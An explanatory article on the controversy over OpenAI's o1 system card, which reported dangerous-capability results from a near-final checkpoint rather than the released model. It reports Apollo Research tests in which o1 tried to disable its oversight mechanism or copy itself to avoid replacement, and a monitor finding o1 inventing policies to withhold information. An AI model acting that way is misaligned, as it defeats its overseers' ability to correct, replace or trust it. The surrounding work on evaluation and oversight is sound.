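# The dispute over OpenAI's o1 system card and the checkpoints it tested

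## o1, its versions and the rules for testing it

In December 2024, OpenAI released o1, a large language model, which is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text in order to produce text. o1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI published a system card with it, the document in which a developer reports the safety tests it ran. Critics objected that the card did not describe o1, because its results on dangerous capabilities came from an earlier version than the one customers were using. OpenAI replied that the differences were small enough for the results to still apply, and revised the card to list the versions it had tested.

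### How one model comes to have several versions

Developers train a model in stages. The first, pre-training, takes the most computing power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). During this stage, the model learns from a very large body of data through repeated adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which mostly continues whatever text it receives. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce four more quiz questions instead of "Paris".

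Post-training is the training after pre-training that shapes how a model follows instructions, formats its answers and refuses requests. In one method, people mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and the model is trained to give answers more like the preferred ones. OpenAI (2024) reported that Rogo AI, a firm building an assistant for financial analysts, used this method to raise accuracy on its own benchmark from 75% to over 80%. Post-training can therefore change test scores without any new pre-training.

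This matters more for o1 than for most earlier models, because o1's reasoning came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Bengio and colleagues count reinforcement learning as part of post-training. OpenAI's research post *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Two versions of o1 built on the same base model could therefore be nearly identical or quite different, depending on the training done between them.

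A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. A team that saves its model on Monday, trains for four more days and saves it again on Friday has two checkpoints, and can test or release either. Some safety tests take weeks, so a developer that waited for training to end before starting them would have to hold back a finished model while they ran. Testing the Monday checkpoint can reduce that delay, but strictly speaking, the results apply only to that checkpoint.

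### The releases of o1

OpenAI (2024) first used the name o1 publicly on September 12, 2024, when it launched o1-preview in ChatGPT and for developers. It called the model an early preview and, on the same day, published evaluation results for the next update, o1, which it was still developing. The gap between the two versions varied by test. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, OpenAI reported scores of 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1, counting one attempt per problem. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the scores were 73.3% and 77.3%. Some of the difference may reflect thinking time rather than training, because OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking-time setting by default.

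The full o1 followed on December 5, 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it on a livestream, and ChatGPT Plus and Team subscribers got it first, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model* (2024). The disputed results came from a near-final checkpoint that OpenAI never sold, not from the December 5 release.

On the same day, OpenAI added a more expensive plan with an improved version of its reasoning software (Metz, 2024, *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*). This version, o1 pro, was a mode of o1 that spends more computing power on each answer. OpenAI's launch text, *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*, put the price at $200 a month and reported that o1 pro did better than o1 and o1-preview on benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. Users could therefore get better performance from o1 by paying for more computation.

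Twelve days later, on December 17, OpenAI began offering developers the snapshot o1-2024-12-17, which it described as "a new post-trained version" of the model in ChatGPT. The company had adjusted the model's behaviour in response to feedback, and said the capabilities it had evaluated for the system card were intact. It published new benchmark scores for the snapshot. It also planned to move ChatGPT to the snapshot soon, so a subscriber who selected "o1" in December and again some weeks later might be using two different models.

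### What a safety test measures

A system card usually covers several kinds of test. The card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, is typical. In it, OpenAI (2025) reported how often the model refused harmful requests, the results of red teaming, in which outside testers tried to provoke bad behaviour, and how it performed on tests of dangerous capabilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons.

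In many tests of dangerous capabilities, the model must act as well as answer. For that it needs a scaffold, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. The simplest example, from Bengio and colleagues, is access to a calculator for mathematics problems. The scaffolds in safety tests are more elaborate. The American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes, which tested a version of o1 before its release, used a scaffold that runs in a loop. The software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, turns the model's reply into a command, runs that command on an isolated virtual machine and adds the output to the record. It repeats these steps until the model finishes or its allowance runs out (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

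The choice of scaffold can change a score substantially. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, OpenAI recorded 61% for o3-mini with an internal scaffold made for editing and debugging files, and 39% with a public one called Agentless. The higher figure came from a slightly different checkpoint that was not the final one, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap of 22 percentage points.

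Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, uses the term fairly narrowly, for modifying the scaffold to give the agent its best chance at the tasks. OpenAI's usage also includes custom training and better prompts. The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff at the two institutes ran a set of practice tasks, read through the results by hand, rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. Then they ran the full tests, went back to the practice tasks to fix the remaining bugs, and ran everything again. The institutes still warned that a version better optimised for tool use might score higher on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

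Evaluators call a failure spurious when it comes from something like a garbled tool call rather than inability to do the task. Spurious failures make it hard to apply one version's results to the next. When OpenAI asked o3-mini to reproduce code changes that the company's own engineers had made, the model scored 0%. OpenAI suspected poor instruction following, because the model kept trying to call a tool that did not exist despite repeated correction in the prompts. That score is therefore weak evidence about whether the model could have written the code. A little more post-training might fix the tool calls and raise the score sharply, with hardly any change in the underlying skill. More broadly, OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better scaffolds or prompts may always bring out more.

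### The Preparedness Framework

When o1 came out, the rules in force were ones OpenAI had published a year earlier, on December 18, 2023, as a policy for tracking catastrophic risks. It defined these as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) divided them into four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN); persuasion; and model autonomy. A model could rate Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category. The step from Medium to High mattered most for a release.

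| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled operators markedly more productive, for example by more than halving the time key tasks take | Develops high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity across all software, or plans and executes novel attacks from a bare goal |
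| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a novel threat, or lets anyone with basic training create one | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, lets anyone create a known one, or completes the whole process without people |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person able to change opinion across a country | Can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest |
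| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks with a basic scaffold | Does open-ended machine learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself with minimal instruction, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research unaided |

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. Some are hard to test directly, and in practice the company has used indicators, which are evaluation results that suggest a level. Its Preparedness team ran the evaluations, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighed the results and recommended a rating. The company's leadership made the final decision, which the board could overrule.

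Each category got two scores, a pre-mitigation score for the model without its safeguards and a post-mitigation score for the model with them. Both scores come from the same tests, run on different versions of the model. OpenAI later explained that a pre-mitigation model is a research version post-trained to be helpful even when the honest answer is unsafe, while a post-mitigation model has the safety training needed for launch. For example, the pre-mitigation o3-mini did well on detailed questions about making biological weapons, which is evidence of what the model knows. The post-mitigation version reliably refused to answer them, which is evidence of what an ordinary user could get from it.

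OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below in every category after mitigation, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below in every category, except to make it safer. In one of the policy's worked examples, a newly trained model reaches High on persuasion before mitigation. OpenAI must then delay the release until safeguards bring the score down to Medium, and tighten security so that nobody can steal the unprotected model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a second version dated April 15, 2025, has three tracked categories instead of four, but it came too late to govern o1's launch.

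The 2023 text firmly commits OpenAI to testing but defines the timing loosely. For pre-mitigation risk, OpenAI promised evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", and wanted them before, during and after training. A major algorithmic breakthrough would certainly require them, as would a more than twofold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI also promised periodic tests during training runs, "e.g., of checkpoints". For post-mitigation risk, it promised to test models once their safeguards were in place, but set no frequency. In the worked example on persuasion, the team keeps testing both pre- and post-mitigation models through the rest of development, up to the decision to release, but this is an illustration rather than a commitment.

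None of these passages specifically requires OpenAI to test the exact checkpoint it will release. A "non-trivial" change in capability triggers testing, but OpenAI gave no measure of "non-trivial" beyond the two occasions it named. This is somewhat circular, because the company must judge whether a new version's capabilities have changed before it can decide whether to run the tests meant to find that out. The release rule can be read more strictly, since it permits OpenAI to deploy only "models" with a suitable score, which might mean the exact model that customers receive. Both readings depend on whether a checkpoint still counts as the same model after further post-training, and OpenAI did not settle that in these passages.

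OpenAI ran the disputed tests on one version of o1 and released another. If the two versions differ, the test results may not hold for the released one.

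## What the card said had been tested, before and after revision

OpenAI released the o1 system card as a PDF with the model on December 5, 2024, and a revised version is on the company's website. The differences between the two show what a customer could have known at launch and what OpenAI clarified later.

### The December 5 text

The opening part of the PDF does not list checkpoints. OpenAI wrote there that the results concerned "the full family of o1 models", and that numbers for the model in production "may vary slightly". A subscriber who read this on launch day would probably have taken a score for "o1" as the score for the o1 in ChatGPT, or close to it. The caveat could apply to almost any AI product, since developers keep adjusting models after release. Readers could not tell from it which results came from a different checkpoint, or how that checkpoint differed from the one on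 sale.

The card misled at least one careful reader. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often covers AI safety, went through the card section by section in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He had finished a first draft before he realised that much of the data did not describe the released model, and he had to rewrite the post. In his walkthrough, the card moves straight from a section on data and training to the evaluations, with nothing in between on the scope of testing.

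OpenAI had been more specific about at least one test three months earlier, in its September results for o1-preview. It reported that a near-final version of the model scored 74.5% on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test in which the model must find what is wrong with a set of laboratory instructions. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 57%. OpenAI also noted that the models in its graph were still in training.

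### The revised text

OpenAI added a section called "Scope of testing" to the revised card. In it, OpenAI named two checkpoints, o1-near-final-checkpoint and o1-dec5-release, and said they share the same base model. It said the later version was better at format following and instruction following. Format following means producing output in the layout a person or program expects, such as a tool call that software can read. OpenAI "determined that prior frontier testing results are applicable" to the later version.

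OpenAI divided the tests between the two checkpoints as follows. All the examples except the multilingual tests come from Mowshowitz's walkthrough of the December 5 text.

| Group of tests | Version tested | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations | December 5 release | Refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), avoiding invented facts |
| Chain-of-thought safety | December 5 release | Checking the model's written reasoning for signs of deception |
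| Multilingual evaluations | December 5 release | Performance in different languages |
| External red teaming | Near-final checkpoint | Attacks and comparisons by outside testers |
| Preparedness evaluations | Near-final checkpoint | Tests in cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy |

The bottom row matters most for the dispute. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for persuasion and CBRN, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Those ratings cover the model customers received only if OpenAI was right that the test results still applied.

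A preparedness test may use a pre-mitigation or a post-mitigation version of a model, so the checkpoint's name does not fully identify what was tested. In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that it aimed to test the "worst known case" for pre-mitigation risk, using methods that included custom post-training. A pre-mitigation o1 would therefore have differed from the product even if OpenAI had built it from the final checkpoint. The choice of checkpoint is more directly relevant to the post-mitigation version.

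### The outside testers

External red teaming covered more than the name suggests. In the December 5 text, OpenAI grouped four pieces of work together:

- comparisons in which red teamers talked freely with several models and judged which was safer
- a public jailbreaking contest run by the company Gray Swan
- tests for deceptive behaviour by the evaluator Apollo Research
- METR's tests of how well o1 could carry out tasks on its own

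If the revised allocation covers the whole group, Apollo's findings, the most widely reported in the card, came from a version that OpenAI never sold. The newsletter Transformer (2024) reported that Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs, then let it read that the people in charge wanted something else. In 5% of cases, o1 tried to disable the mechanism for overseeing it. In a related test, o1 learned that its developers planned to replace it and tried to copy itself elsewhere in 2% of cases. Both Transformer and *Top AI labs aren’t doing enough to ensure AI is safe*, by Fortune's AI editor, Kahn (2024), presented these as results for o1. The opening of the December 5 card gave them little basis for doing otherwise. The findings may well hold for the released model too, but rates this low could shift with fairly small changes in training.

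METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint. It found that the model, with a scaffold tailored to o1, did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. Mowshowitz assumed from this performance that METR had used the full o1, and he was more alarmed by METR's findings than by Apollo's. He was wrong about the version, but that does not make the result less worrying, because a later version with better instruction following might do better.

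Jailbreaking contest results can depend on when and how the testing happens. In the December card, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, which OpenAI attributed to o1 giving better answers once someone had got past its defences. For Gray Swan's o3-mini contest, which opened on January 4, 2025, OpenAI reported success rates of 1.9% against o1 and 4.0% against GPT-4o. This reversal does not show that the released o1 was safer than the near-final checkpoint, because the challenges may have differed and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o further since the o1 card. But it is a good reason to record which version each group of testers had.

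### What the list left out

OpenAI's list has only two entries, and it includes neither o1 pro nor the December 17 snapshot for developers. OpenAI may have left out o1 pro because it is a mode and not a separate model, but a capability test on the ordinary mode could miss whatever o1 pro's extra computation adds.

The allocation also leaves out the American and British government tests because, as Kahn noted, OpenAI did not report their results in the card. The two institutes were a little imprecise about what they had tested. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the overview released on December 18 by NIST, the American standards agency, identifies the model as o1, "released December 5, 2024". In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI described a pre-deployment version without the full set of mitigations planned for the public release. The December 5 date must therefore refer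 to the product's launch, not the exact version they tested.

The institutes did not name the checkpoint they tested, so matching it to OpenAI's list takes some guesswork. Their formatting problems suggest they tested a version from before OpenAI improved format following, probably the near-final checkpoint or an earlier one.

### How much the revision changed

The figures in the first seven tables are the same in both texts. One of them measures how often o1 followed a system message, which has the highest priority, when it conflicted with a message from a developer building on the model. Mowshowitz quoted a score of 0.80 from the December 5 text, and OpenAI still gave o1 the same score on this test in the o3-mini card at the end of January.

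The revision changed the labels on those seven tables but not the results. A language model's answers vary from one run to the next, so if OpenAI had repeated these tests on another checkpoint for the revision, some of the figures would almost certainly have changed. Most likely, the safety figures had come from the December 5 release all along, and OpenAI only made this clear later.

The labels still affected how people read the results. Once Mowshowitz learned that OpenAI had run some tests on an earlier version, he assumed it had done so for the ordinary safety tests as well. He explained o1's lack of progress in refusing harmful requests by saying that OpenAI had not tested the released o1. He made a similar assumption about StrongReject, a benchmark of common jailbreak techniques, on which o1's performance had declined. He hoped the released o1 had reversed the decline, but had no way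 to check.

The revised allocation contradicts him on both points. That helps OpenAI, since the company had run its safety tests on the product itself. But if the StrongReject result also stayed the same, the weakness was in the model customers were using and could not be attributed to an unfinished checkpoint.

Chain-of-thought safety is a similar case. OpenAI used an automated monitor to look for deception in o1's reasoning and answers, and the monitor flagged 0.17% of responses. In about half of those, o1 invented a policy and left out information because of it. Readers who had heard about the earlier checkpoint could not tell from the December 5 text whether the 0.17% described the released model. In the revised text, OpenAI said it had run this group of tests on the December 5 release.

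The revision also gave critics more specific claims to dispute. "May vary slightly" is hard to test because OpenAI did not explain what might vary or why. In the revised text, OpenAI stated that the two versions shared a base model and described the kind of training that separated them. Outsiders could now ask whether better instruction following would raise scores in areas such as hacking or autonomous coding.

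### When OpenAI made the change

The web page still carries the line "Updated: December 5, 2024", but OpenAI probably added the list of checkpoints later without changing the date. The date probably marks when the new card replaced the o1 system card that OpenAI had published in September, which covered o1-preview and o1-mini. On December 6, Transformer described the new card as an updated version. It is unlikely that the list was on the website from launch day and missing only from the PDF.

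Early commentary also suggests that OpenAI's website did not yet list the checkpoints. On launch day, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel complained that o1 looked worse than o1-preview on OpenAI's own benchmarks. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. In the exchange as Mowshowitz reproduced it, roon was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better". Another user asked why OpenAI did not revise the paper. Neither remark makes much sense if the list was already there. Transformer also cited only roon for the mismatch and gave no explanation for it.

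On the morning of December 11, Mowshowitz sent OpenAI a draft of his post and asked which parts of the card reflected the full o1 or o1 pro. He had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of December 13. If the "Scope of testing" section had existed by then, OpenAI could have answered much of his question by linking to it. The lack of an answer is the best evidence that the revision came after December 13, although the press office may just have been too busy to answer.

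The evidence is weaker after that. Kahn wrote on December 17 that OpenAI "did not update its system card to reflect the updated model", but he was relaying Mowshowitz's post and may not have checked the website again. In the week that the December 17 snapshot reached developers, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #95* that he would have held o1 back until the card was ready, which he thought would have taken a day or two at most. He did not mention a revision, and he probably would have if he had known of one, because he had asked for exactly this information.

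The revision may have been made slightly earlier. By December 19, a METR staff member had pointed out that METR tested an earlier checkpoint and that the card mentioned this. If the remark referred to the revised text, the change came between December 13 and December 19. But it might equally have referred to a note beside METR's results in the December 5 text, which Mowshowitz could have overlooked. Because that text may have included such a note, the missing list at the front of the PDF does not prove that OpenAI disclosed nothing about checkpoints at launch.

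None of this commentary establishes the latest date by which OpenAI could have revised the o1 card. The o3-mini card of January 31, 2025 has a "Scope of testing" section, so OpenAI had adopted the format by then, and a revision between mid-December and late January would be consistent with that. The web page still shows the launch date, so a new reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had listed the checkpoints from the start.

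## The case that the card did not describe o1

People noticed the mismatch because o1's scores looked too low. Dylan Patel complained on launch day that o1 looked worse than o1-preview. He suspected that OpenAI had tried to make o1 more practical to run, either by letting it think for less time or by quantising it (storing its weights with less precision) too heavily.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced, roon told Patel that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. Patel asked what that version was, and roon replied that the o1 on sale should be better than the checkpoint behind the "MLE" scores, which measure skill in machine learning engineering. In another thread, roon said that OpenAI had run the preparedness evaluations on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. This went well beyond Patel's complaint, because OpenAI uses those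 evaluations to decide whether it may release a model.

The clearest early account of what OpenAI had tested therefore came from one employee's pseudonymous posts. If the older checkpoint had scored somewhat higher, Patel would have had no reason to complain, and the question might not have come up for weeks.

Mowshowitz had become suspicious for a different reason. In his first draft, written before he knew about the checkpoints, he refused to believe OpenAI's results showing that o1 was hardly better than o1-preview on questions about radiological and nuclear weapons and that it had made no progress on model autonomy.

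In the finished post he complained that OpenAI had communicated badly, had published the wrong information, might not have tested the model it released, had failed to draw out the model's full abilities, and had published nothing on o1 pro. Some of these complaints hold up much better than others against the revised card.

### Poor communication

Mowshowitz argued that even if OpenAI was moving too fast to update the results in the card, it could have found time to write that they were out of date. This complaint is hard to answer, because roon had more or less conceded it on launch day and the explanation OpenAI later added was only a few sentences long.

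In his December 11 message, Mowshowitz also asked how OpenAI planned to handle such cases in future. He had received no substantive reply by December 13.

Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, also criticized how OpenAI corrected the card. In a January 2025 LessWrong post, he credited Mowshowitz with raising the problem first and complained that OpenAI had made its changes quietly. OpenAI dated the new section December 19, 2024, in a note to the revised PDF, but Johnston found that it first appeared in archived copies between January 6 and 7, 2025. Both dates could be right if OpenAI wrote the section in December and posted it in January, which would mean readers went a month without it.

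The January date also helps OpenAI a little. It suggests that the METR staff member's December remark referred to the launch text, so OpenAI probably disclosed from the start that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint. But that disclosure would not have told readers that OpenAI's own dangerous capability results came from an earlier version.

Johnston thought the practical stakes were small, because OpenAI was about to release o3, o1's successor. Johnston worried instead about OpenAI's habits, calling the period a "dress rehearsal" for truly powerful AI, when companies would face much more pressure. Johnston was frustrated that OpenAI was already struggling to follow its own framework and to be open about what it did.

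### Wrong information

Mowshowitz opened his post by saying that o1 had no proper system card apart from the reports by outside red teamers. He had this almost backwards, because the outside red teamers were the ones who had the near-final checkpoint.

Mowshowitz wrongly attributed two of o1's results to an older checkpoint, although OpenAI had run both sets of tests on the version it released. The first result was on OpenAI's harder set of harmful requests, where GPT-4o scored below 90%, o1-mini and o1-preview did substantially better, and o1 brought no further improvement. The second concerned invented facts. OpenAI's tests showed only a modest gain over GPT-4o, but the economist Tyler Cowen had reported a clear reduction in the full o1, so Mowshowitz presumed that the model had improved late in training.

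These errors also weaken Mowshowitz's repeated use of scores no better than o1-preview's as a sign that OpenAI had tested an inferior model. The released o1 also scored no better than o1-preview on the refusal tests and on a multilingual version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Such a score may just mean that the model did not improve at that task, or that the test was too easy to show improvement. Mowshowitz also called the tested version "substantially worse" than the release, which was a stronger claim than anything roon had said.

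OpenAI is partly to blame for these mistakes, since it could have prevented them by answering his email. The mistakes still matter, because a good part of the card did describe o1.

The complaint is valid for the preparedness results, which all came from the near-final checkpoint. Mowshowitz went too far in calling the cybersecurity result completely obsolete and saying that it "tells us nothing". A test on a near-final checkpoint is evidence about the released model, and how strong that evidence is depends on how much changed between the two. But readers could not judge this in December, because they did not know that there were two versions.

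### Whether OpenAI tested the model it released

Mowshowitz raised this only as a possibility. He assumed that OpenAI had rerun its preparedness tests on the final o1 before settling its risk ratings, and he wanted the company to confirm it. In the revised card, OpenAI wrote instead that it had judged the earlier results applicable. It would hardly have needed to make that judgement if it had repeated the tests, so the revision strengthens the charge.

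He had also hoped that the American and British institutes had tested the released version, and thought it would be "very bad" if they had not, but they too had a pre-deployment version. As far as the published record shows, nobody ran a full set of dangerous capability tests on the December 5 release before customers received it.

Whether this broke OpenAI's own rules is less clear. Mowshowitz wrote that it went against "the whole point" of system cards and the Preparedness Framework. His point about their purpose is fair, since people read a system card to learn about the model they will use. But it broke the text of the framework only on the stricter reading, in which "models" means the exact version that customers get.

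### Weak elicitation and o1 pro

Mowshowitz thought o1 did so badly on many of the preparedness tests that the scores were a poor guide even to the earlier checkpoint. Although passing such a test proves an ability, a model can have the ability and still fail, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its results were a lower bound on the risk. Mowshowitz replied that anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound.

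To support the charge, he contrasted OpenAI's flat results on autonomy with METR's more impressive ones, which he believed came from the full o1. But METR also tested an earlier checkpoint, so a difference between the tested and released versions probably does not explain the contrast. METR's tailored scaffold or the different tasks the two organisations used might explain it. Weak elicitation is therefore a somewhat more plausible explanation than he realised.

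The revised card does little to settle this, because knowing which checkpoint OpenAI tested doesn't show how hard its staff tried to get good performance out of it. The two problems can also compound each other. A model that follows instructions poorly and gets little help from its testers may fail for reasons that a bit more training would remove. Mowshowitz doubted that o1 would prove to be High in any category, but feared that the same mistakes could lead OpenAI to underrate a later model that was High.

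The revision also did not resolve the complaint about o1 pro. As Johnston pointed out, OpenAI did not mention o1 pro in the new section. It said only that the card covered the two listed checkpoints, and not the December 17 update or any future one. One sentence saying whether the results applied to o1 pro, and why, would have dealt with much of the problem. Mowshowitz finished his post without knowing who had tested o1 pro, if anyone had, or how long before launch OpenAI had stopped changing the model.

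### Incentives to cut testing short

A mismatch like this can occur without bad faith. A researcher at a company racing its rivals may have a useful new model and be confident that it cannot cause a catastrophe. If critics want the company to repeat weeks of testing because the model has improved slightly since the last round, and no law requires it, the researcher will probably treat the existing results as close enough and get on with other work.

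If that is roughly what happened, a test's quality depends partly on how easy it is to run, because it can't protect anyone if companies skip it. The remedy would be to design tests so easy to run that even someone who thinks they are pointless has no reason to skip them. On this view, shaming companies achieves little because it doesn't make the tests less of a nuisance to run.

The explanation fits roon's post about the workload. Kahn quoted roon as writing that a 100-page report on preparedness "has to be done in parallel with post training improvements". Easier tests would also help with the checkpoint problem. If a company could run all its tests automatically overnight, it could run them again on the final version and publish both sets of results.

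Some of the most useful testing is slow, though, because people have to read through failures, fix the scaffold and try again. Skipping that work would speed up the tests but make the elicitation worse. The pessimism about public criticism also looks overdone here, since OpenAI added its list of checkpoints after Mowshowitz and others complained. It may be right in a narrower sense, because OpenAI explained its results without rerunning the tests.

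Kahn put more weight on competition. He objected to roon's phrase "has to be done" because OpenAI could have finished the model first and tested it afterwards. He thought it had not done so because it feared that more testing would slow it down relative to its rivals. He compared OpenAI to a drug company that changes an approved medicine, perhaps by adding a substance that helps the body absorb it. The company must then prove to the FDA that the new version has the same safety profile.

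As Kahn described the rule, the drug company has to show that the change does not affect safety, which need not mean repeating every trial. Applied to o1, the rule would have required OpenAI to give someone outside the company evidence, before the launch, that the two checkpoints were equivalent. OpenAI concluded in its revised card that the old results still applied, but the revised card came after the launch and no regulator had to accept its conclusion.

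Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, similarly told Kahn that companies could set and enforce their own safety standards. He said a sandwich shop had to meet more legal safety standards than they did. Outside testing has not fully solved this problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that Britain's AISI could not properly verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the company had no obligation to listen to its testers.

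Haste explains the poor system card better than deliberate strategy does. A reader who commented under Mowshowitz's post suggested, more cynically, that a poor card lets OpenAI avoid both the bad press of publishing none and the competitive disadvantage of publishing a good one. This is possible, but the published scores made a new flagship product look worse than its own preview, and an employee had to urge people to ignore them. A company managing its image would probably have avoided that.

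### What outside trackers recorded

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade the main AI developers' safety practices. Kahn reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a D+, while Anthropic did best with a C. Tegmark attributed the low grades mainly to the companies' lack of ideas about how to control increasingly powerful systems, which is a much broader failing than mislabelling a set of results.

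In February 2025, Johnston launched the Seoul Tracker, a report card on the safety policies that sixteen companies had promised to adopt when they met at a 2024 summit in Seoul. It covers what the companies promised and, where there is evidence, what they did. Johnston found both compliance and quality much worse than hoped, but advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

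OpenAI stated in the o3-mini system card, released at the end of January 2025, that the post-mitigation model was the final checkpoint unless otherwise specified. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, called this "big if true", provided that OpenAI's testers had also had time to do proper elicitation and fix spurious failures.

After OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the company had ignored its 2023 promises to test models fine-tuned for each particular kind of misuse and to have independent auditors check its results. The promised testing is more demanding than the pre-mitigation testing OpenAI described, because a model trained to be generally helpful has had no special training in, say, hacking. An auditor who asked which model had produced each score would probably have caught the o1 mismatch before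 launch. Stein-Perlman later complained in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that nothing makes companies run their tests well or interpret them properly.

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* compared how developers reported tests of seven systems, including Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. It judged OpenAI's reporting on o1 the most transparent because it gave results both before and after mitigation. Critics could object that the card's results came from the wrong version of o1 partly because OpenAI had published so many of them.

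Not every critic thought OpenAI had to finish all its tests before a launch. Mowshowitz objected that the company might not have tested the model it released. AI Lab Watch considered delays burdensome and usually unnecessary, and preferred a safety buffer, a cautious allowance for how much better a model might do with improved elicitation or better tests, to rushing to finish every test before launch. On that reasoning, results from a near-final checkpoint could be good enough if they fell far below the level that would block a release. OpenAI did not mention a buffer in its 2025 framework.

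## OpenAI's case that the results still applied

OpenAI defended the card in two short official statements, one in its December 17 announcement to developers and one in the revised card. The fuller explanation came from roon, whose posts were candid but did not commit the company to anything.

### The official argument

In the scope section of the revised card, OpenAI argued roughly as follows:

1. The near-final checkpoint and the December 5 release have the same base model.
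2. Only incremental post-training separates them.
3. That training improved format following and instruction following.
4. The dangerous capability results from the first version therefore apply to the second.

This reasoning is sensible. A chemistry student who spends a week learning to fill in exam papers properly may get higher marks, because the examiner can now read every answer, but won't know any more chemistry. If OpenAI's last round of training had a similar effect, the released model would almost certainly lack any dangerous ability that the near-final checkpoint lacked.

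Some figures that OpenAI published later are consistent with this argument, as different post-training made little difference to what the model knew. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI gave scores for two versions of that model, one with safety training and one without. On 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory procedures, they scored 23% and 18%. On 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering, both did about as well as o1 and o1-preview.

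Scores can vary much more between versions of a model on tasks that require tools. In one task, a model had to find a virus's genetic sequence in a public archive. The version of o1-preview with safety training scored 100%, and the version without it scored 0%. Trouble with the tools is a likelier cause than refusals, because OpenAI had trained the failing version not to refuse. Two versions of o1 both scored 83% on the same task, so versions do not always differ this much. But the student analogy does not hold for tasks like these, because a model that cannot produce a valid command cannot hack into anything. For a model acting on its own, following the format is part of the ability.

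Outsiders cannot check the first two steps of OpenAI's argument, because the company keeps its weights and training records private. There is no particular reason to doubt that the two versions had the same base model, but that is less reassuring for o1 than for an ordinary chatbot, because o1 learned to reason during post-training. The meaning of "incremental" therefore matters a lot, and OpenAI did not say whether it meant little computing power, little time or little effect. A small amount of training can have a large effect. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that reasoning advances "can unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm".

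US AISI and UK AISI ran into tool-call and formatting problems, which were an obvious thing for OpenAI to fix before launch. This gives the third step some outside support, but it does not rule out improvements elsewhere.

The fourth step is a judgement. OpenAI did not say in that section who made it, or whether they made it before the launch. The timing matters because the Safety Advisory Group was supposed to weigh the evidence before OpenAI released a model. The judgement was part of the release decision if OpenAI made it on December 4, but only a defence of that decision if OpenAI made it two weeks later.

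OpenAI was still better placed than anyone else to judge whether the results applied. Its staff knew what data and rewards they had used in the last weeks of training, and they could compare the two versions at any time. US AISI and UK AISI warned that an updated version might give different findings, but they had only limited time with the model and could not know what OpenAI would do to it next, so their warning is not evidence that o1 changed much.

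### The December 17 snapshot

OpenAI made a similar claim about the next version of o1. It wrote that the snapshot for developers improved the model's behaviour "while maintaining the frontier capabilities we evaluated in our o1 System Card". The announcement included new benchmark scores but no new preparedness results.

"Maintaining" is ambiguous. To a developer choosing a model, it means that o1 has not become worse, but a safety reviewer wants to know that o1 has not become much better at anything dangerous. OpenAI was addressing developers, and it told them in the same announcement that the snapshot had set new records on several benchmarks, so it cannot have meant that every ability had stayed the same.

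The preparedness results in the card came from the near-final checkpoint, so by December 17 OpenAI was applying them to a model that had been through at least two more rounds of post-training. Each round may have been small, but readers could not tell how much they changed the model in total. OpenAI also left the snapshot out of the revised card's scope, so the public case for applying the results to it rests mainly on this one clause.

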